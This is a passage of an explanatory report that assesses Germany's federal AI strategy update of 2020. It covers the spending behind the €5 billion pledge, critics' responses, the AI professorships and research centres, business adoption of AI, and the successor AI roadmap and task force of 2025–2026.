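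Under the more generous reading of the €5 billion, ordinary programmes also count, and this reading can be tested with the wide count alone. There is no comparable total for 2019 to 2021, but BMBF's AI spending in those years came to €248 million. If this was a third of all federal AI spending, the total was about €740 million. Adding the €1.54 billion for 2022 and 2023 and the €836 million for 2024 gives about €3.1 billion. The government would then have needed to spend another €1.9 billion in 2025 to reach €5 billion, more than twice the amount committed for 2024.

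This estimate could be off by several hundred million euros. BMBF's early figures may omit projects that it would have included later, and ministries could still commit more money during 2024. But the gap is large enough that ordinary programmes probably did not close all of it, at least as the government counted them.

It is also unclear whether AI spending was still growing by then. In August 2023, the KI Bundesverband warned of substantial cuts across ministries in the draft 2024 budget, although BMBF planned an increase. According to the Bundesregierung, AI's share of the federal budget was 0.19 percent in 2023 and about 0.18 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure covers only money committed by February 2024, so it does not prove a cut.

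### Gaps in the records

AI spending is hard to trace partly because German budget lines follow types of expenditure and areas of government, with no category for "digital", let alone for AI. In its 2021 answer to the Greens, the federal government said that compiling an overview took so much work that it could do so only after parliament had passed the final budget. Each ministry also decided which spending was relevant to each particular question. The government nevertheless insisted that all budget lines were set out transparently. This is true of the individual lines, but a line for medical research does not show which of its projects use AI.

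Adding up individual programmes does not solve the problem. The OECD lists €280 million for the economics ministry's AI innovation competition, €81 million for BMBF's AI grants to smaller companies and €64.7 million for AI service centres, which offer computing power and advice. Other entries combine AI with other purposes or include money from outside the federal budget. For example, the €125 million for centres that advise companies on digitalisation and AI comes from the European Social Fund as well as federal and state budgets. The list also gives €1.17 million for the Gauss Centre, which is surely a mistake, since the organisation runs three national supercomputing centres.

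The government does not appear to have published a final account since the funding period ended in 2025. In December 2025, the Greens asked how AI research funding was split between developing AI methods and using AI in other sciences. The renamed research ministry replied for the government that it could not clearly separate projects that use AI for scientific purposes from the rest. It did provide totals for a few programmes, including the Humboldt professorships and three graduate schools in AI (about €25 million for the schools). The government's latest payment figure for the whole strategy seems to be the €1.97 billion from March 2024.

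## What critics expected and what was delivered

When the cabinet adopted the update, most critics accepted the €5 billion but complained about priorities, speed and the lack of any test for success. The amount became a bigger issue in 2023, when researchers and companies compared it with US and Chinese investment.

### The first reactions

In November 2019, more than a year before the update, the industry association Bitkom (2019) called the implementation of the first strategy disappointing and complained that €500 million a year had so far had almost no effect. This was a harsh verdict after one year, since ministries could spend only €50 million of the first tranche in 2019. Bitkom also advised the government to concentrate on autonomous mobility and personalised medicine.

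On the day the cabinet adopted the update, Bitkom president Achim Berg criticised its lack of clear priorities and of targets for its many individual projects. He argued that without targets, nobody could later measure success or change course if necessary. He also asked the next government to update the strategy again.

The internet industry association eco was more pleased. It welcomed the government's reluctance to regulate AI in advance and its new attention to getting companies to use AI, on which the 2018 strategy had offered little that was concrete. But eco's chair, Oliver Süme, wanted clearer priorities at EU level so that the strategy would not remain "just a wish list".

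eco also promoted a study it had published with the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which put the potential gain from AI at more than 13 percent of GDP, or about €488 billion, by 2025. That year has passed, but the forecast is hard to mark as wrong because it assumed that AI would be in use throughout the country. Both associations represent companies that stood to gain from funding and light regulation. Their statements are good evidence of what the industry hoped for, and much weaker evidence of how well the programmes worked.

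The liberal FDP-Fraktion's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), a parliamentary motion of 13 April, said that the strategy's projects were uncoordinated and that the government was behind schedule. It also called for transparent criteria for measuring what the government had achieved since 2018.

The research committee debated the motion and the update together on 5 May, and every other group voted against the motion, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). The groups disagreed less than the vote suggests. The FDP mocked the government for starting 23 sentences with "We want", but it also praised the long list of measures as largely sensible and called the funding reasonable.

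The Greens were more worried about the money. They told the committee that ministries had paid out only €137 million in 2020, including €50 million from the research ministry (BMBF), and that at this rate it would take 35 years to spend €5 billion. The government replied that grants run for several years and that ministries normally pay out about 10 percent in the first. Later figures support the government, since payments had reached €1.97 billion by March 2024. But the Greens' description of the €5 billion as "very virtual" also proved fair, because only €3.5 billion of additional funds had appeared by then.

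### The dispute over indicators

Before the update came out, the FDP asked why the government had decided against performance indicators for the strategy. The government replied in November 2020 that it was compiling indicators and would keep developing them to follow trends in AI and assess its own measures.

It did not list these indicators or give target values for them, either there or in the update. As a possible starting point, the FDP had pointed to indicators that the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung developed in 2019 and tested with the AI initiative appliedAI.

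The government also lacked basic data. It told the FDP that it had no exact statistics on the number of AI researchers in Germany and no comparable figures on AI spin-offs from all the research organisations, because there was no generally accepted definition of AI. That does make counting difficult, but the government could have picked a definition and kept to it. Five years later, it still had no data on how many AI experts trained in Germany were moving abroad, although keeping them in the country was one of the update's aims.

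When research minister Anja Karliczek presented the update to the Bundestag in April 2021, she argued for patience and did not mention indicators. Her example was the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make the most advanced computer chips. German suppliers play a central part in these machines after decades of public funding for microelectronics. This is a fair argument against judging research policy after two years, but she also said that the government had funded AI research since the 1980s, so AI had already had about as much time as microelectronics.

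Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the FDP, who had signed the April 2021 motion, became research minister in the next government. Its coalition agreement promised to strengthen investment in AI "measurably". When the AfD asked in 2024 what this meant, her ministry answered for the federal government that both higher spending and better results from it could help make Germany a leading location for AI, but gave no figure for either.

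Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the government consults, runs a website called *AI Monitoring*, which is the closest thing to a public tracker of progress. It counts, for example, 7,042 scientific articles in 2025. Such counts help track trends, but they do not show whether the government achieved its aims.

### One hundred professorships

Critics watched the promise of 100 additional AI professorships most closely. Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020) described a "hard road" to the target and warned that Germany needed more than extra professorships to compete at the top level. In the question that led to the federal government's November 2020 answer, *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, AfD members said they expected the government to miss the target for the foreseeable future.

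They were wrong about the number. A CDU/CSU question from August 2024, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, cites a BMBF press release and dates the hundredth professorship to 6 May 2022. The count continued to rise after that:

| Date | AI professorships counted | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 28 | Bundesregierung |
| May 2021 | 45 | Bundestag committee report |
| May 2022 | 100 | CDU/CSU question, citing BMBF |
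| July 2024 | 150 | Plattform Lernende Systeme |

These posts may not all have been additional. Of the first 28, 15 came from the tenure-track programme, which the federal government and the *Länder* had set up in 2016, two years before the AI strategy. The AfD also complained about posts with only a loose connection to AI, such as a chair in civil law and technology law at Berlin's Humboldt University.

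The government replied that the strategy was a framework for existing and future funding, and that leaving out established programmes would distort the picture. Including them is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything the state does for AI, but it is a poor way to show what the strategy added, because universities would probably have filled many of the tenure-track posts anyway.

The May 2021 figure is also odd because the government said that women held 25 of the 45 posts, while Bitkom had put their share of all AI professorships at 15.9 percent the year before. BMBF had been funding AI research groups led by women since June 2019 and may have counted some of their leaders, but it did not give the committee a breakdown that would settle this.

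The Humboldt professorships are a better test because the government created this branch of the award for the strategy and reserved it for researchers working abroad. An appointment therefore could not leave a gap at another German university, a danger the FDP had raised. The government beat its overall target by half, but universities had filled only 20 of the 30 Humboldt posts planned as part of it by the end of 2024, according to the Bundesregierung.

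Smaller programmes had mixed results too. The three Zuse graduate schools had supported 420 master's and doctoral students by December 2025, and about 58 percent of those supported in 2024 were foreign nationals. A networking programme for young AI researchers abroad reached 537 people, but only 23 or more of them, about 4 percent, are known to have later taken longer-term jobs in Germany. The programme cost just €217,000 in 2025.

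### Centres, hubs and supercomputers

The government kept its promise to the university centres. In March 2021, it signed an agreement with the *Länder*, with planned funding of €100 million a year for the five centres. In December 2025, the government confirmed in *Verankerung von KI-Kompetenzen in der Hochschulbildung und Konsequenzen des Programmendes* that it and the host states were funding all six AI centres of excellence permanently. That permanent funding is probably the update's most durable result. The Dresden/Leipzig centre alone planned up to 12 new AI professorships and a Humboldt professorship, according to idw.

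The network of at least twelve centres and hubs was easier to achieve. In May 2021, five months after the update, BMBF was funding six Digital Health Progress Hubs, which, with the six centres, made twelve. The government got there largely with institutions and funding calls that predated the update. It planned further hubs for the circular economy and possibly for production, and the economics ministry wanted to attach two hubs to its advice centres for smaller firms.

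The health hubs are also the clearest case of a pandemic measure that went ahead. Their topics included pandemic management, and BMBF set aside €50 million for them until 2025. This funding doesn't show that doctors treated patients better or that health offices predicted outbreaks earlier. Testing that would require comparing hospitals and practices inside the hubs with similar ones outside.

In May 2021, the health hubs were already running, but the government still only intended to fund the circular-economy hubs from the Future Package. Opening a hub is also a weak measure of environmental success, because the update aimed for manufacturers to use more recycled plastic, which also depends on oil prices and packaging rules.

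Jülich opened JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, in September 2025, almost five years after the strategy update. The government said in February 2024 that researchers were already using public supercomputers to train large AI models, for instance in the OpenGPT-X project. In December 2025, the government was planning "AI factories", or computing centres for AI, at Jülich and Stuttgart.

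European networking advanced more modestly. BMBF and the French research ministry opened a joint call worth about €10 million in October 2020. The Greens thought Germany's €5 million share could pay only for small projects and would have little effect. GAIA-X, the European data project, had 212 members by May 2021, but the Left party complained that coordination problems and bureaucracy were slowing it down.

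The programme for AI in higher education is unusual because independent evaluators examined it. They found that it had largely achieved its two goals, training specialists and improving teaching with AI, although projects had trouble recruiting staff. The programme ended in 2025 without a successor, and the government left it to the *Länder* and universities to use the results.

Students were less impressed, giving university courses on AI skills an average of 2.7 out of 5 stars in a winter 2024/25 survey that the Greens cited. Both findings can be true, since the evaluators looked at funded projects while the students rated universities in general.

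### Business use of AI

The update took its baseline for business from the economics ministry's survey, in which about 6 percent of companies used AI. In its question about indicators, the FDP cited a 2019 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 4 percent were using AI and another 2 percent were introducing it. The two surveys do not quite agree, because the ministry's 6 percent were all already using AI.

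Meanwhile, the government expanded its advice for smaller firms. By November 2020, more than 50 AI trainers were working at 16 centres, and over 200 people from chambers of commerce and crafts were taking a course that would let them pass on the basics. These figures don't show how many companies then adopted AI, and in the committee the FDP criticised the lack of figures on users and target groups.

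The government now has a target for business use of AI. The 2026 AI roadmap aims for about 50 percent of manufacturing companies to use AI in their core processes by 2030, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. This target is not directly comparable with the six percent figure, which covered more than manufacturing and was not limited to core processes. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot might count as an AI user in a general survey, but would not count towards the new target.

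Even comparable surveys would not prove that the strategy caused a rise, because chatbots that require no AI specialist arrived in late 2022 and would have spread through German offices without AI trainers. To isolate the trainers' effect, the government would need to compare firms that received advice with similar firms that did not.

### Was the sum large enough?

In September 2023, Humboldt professors meeting in Aachen called for more investment in AI to secure Germany's technological independence. One told the newspaper *Die Welt* that the situation was so serious that investment had to rise tenfold. The AfD raised this in the question that the government answered in February 2024.

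If the tenfold increase applied to federal spending, it would have meant €7.7 billion a year, more than the whole €5 billion commitment up to 2025. Ministries had invested €1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023, or €770 million a year. The professors had an interest in research funding, but the government had recruited them as world leaders in their fields, which made their warning awkward to dismiss.

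The German government replied that Germany and Europe were in a "very good position". It pointed out that Germany was among the top five countries by AI publications and a leader in robotics and medical applications. It also said the professors' declaration largely overlapped with measures it had already started.

With this answer, the government avoided the question of whether public and private funding was sufficient. It said in the same document that it had no overall picture of private investment in AI. Germany's publication ranking was hardly evidence of progress either, because the country had already ranked fifth in the 2020 update.

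Estimates of private investment also vary widely. The AfD cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index of $2.3 billion for Germany in 2022, compared with $47.3 billion for the United States and $13.4 billion for China. Plattform Lernende Systeme, citing the OECD, puts investment in Germany at €58 billion in 2023, the highest in the EU. Investment did not grow twenty-five-fold in a year, so the two figures must measure different things, and they can be used to support opposite views of whether Germany is falling behind.

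The OECD also reviewed AI in Germany, comparing the country with others, examining progress on the strategy and recommending policies. The review combined statistics with interviews, which gives it a broader basis than a lobby statement or a ministry's list of measures. It was not entirely independent, since it drew partly on an OECD research programme that the German government pays for. Such a review can identify strengths and weaknesses, but it cannot show how Germany would have developed without the strategy.

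The government itself provided the strongest evidence that the commitment was too small for some purposes. In the February 2024 answer, it said that companies in Germany, especially smaller firms and start-ups, still had too little computing capacity for large AI models. Yet it had also rejected the AI association KI Bundesverband's proposal for a dedicated AI computing centre, calling it unsuitable and saying there was no money for it in the budget.

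The KI Bundesverband (2023) had already complained that BMBF's Action Plan would only expand existing supercomputing centres and contained no firm funding for doing so. The association was promoting its own project, but the government's admission supports its criticism, though not necessarily its proposed solution. The government preferred to improve companies' access to public computers through its AI service centres.

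The €5 billion committed in 2020 was enough to pay for research centres, professorships and hundreds of projects, but not to also give German companies the computing power to compete with the leading American developers. The European Commission expects a single AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre of the kind now under discussion for training AI models, to cost €3 billion to €5 billion to build and run, with most of the money coming from private investors.

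### What replaced the update

On 30 July 2025, a new government led by the Christian Democrats adopted the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a programme for key technologies, including AI. The research ministry, now called BMFTR, published the agenda's AI roadmap in May 2026. It contains the kind of targets Bitkom had found missing in 2020. The roadmap sets numbered milestones with dates, indicators and responsible ministries, and includes a target of four times as many AI start-ups in 2030 as in 2025.

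Not all the new targets are easy to check. The roadmap calls for "substantially" more AI products from Germany. The BMFTR (2026) wants 10 percent of economic output to be AI-based by 2030, but whether Germany reaches that target depends heavily on what counts as AI-based. If a carmaker uses AI to inspect its welds, the ministry could count the value of the whole car, the cost of the inspection or only the money saved.

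The government also lowered its ambitions. Karliczek had wanted Germany to be number one in key technologies, but by August 2026 the government was aiming for third place in AI. The news report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) interpreted this as apparently giving up on a real top position.

A month earlier, the Chancellery had set up a task force to review the government's current AI measures, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the result in November. The government now wants Germany to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and considers the next 12 to 18 months decisive. It plans to secure access to the world's best AI models while developing European ones as a fallback. It also plans to support specialised industrial models and research into new kinds of AI and chips.

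The government has also added a task that played little part in 2020, the independent evaluation of advanced AI models. In October 2026, it said it was building up its ability to do this, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). The November plan includes expanding an AI safety institute.

Some of the criticism could have been made in 2020. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, objects in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) that only ministries sat on the task force and that they mostly listed things they were already planning. It adds that the new projects still lack money or legal backing. The group campaigns for society to have a stronger role in AI policy and thinks the plan neglects this, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with an industrial programme. But the next few federal budgets will show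 whether it is right about the money.
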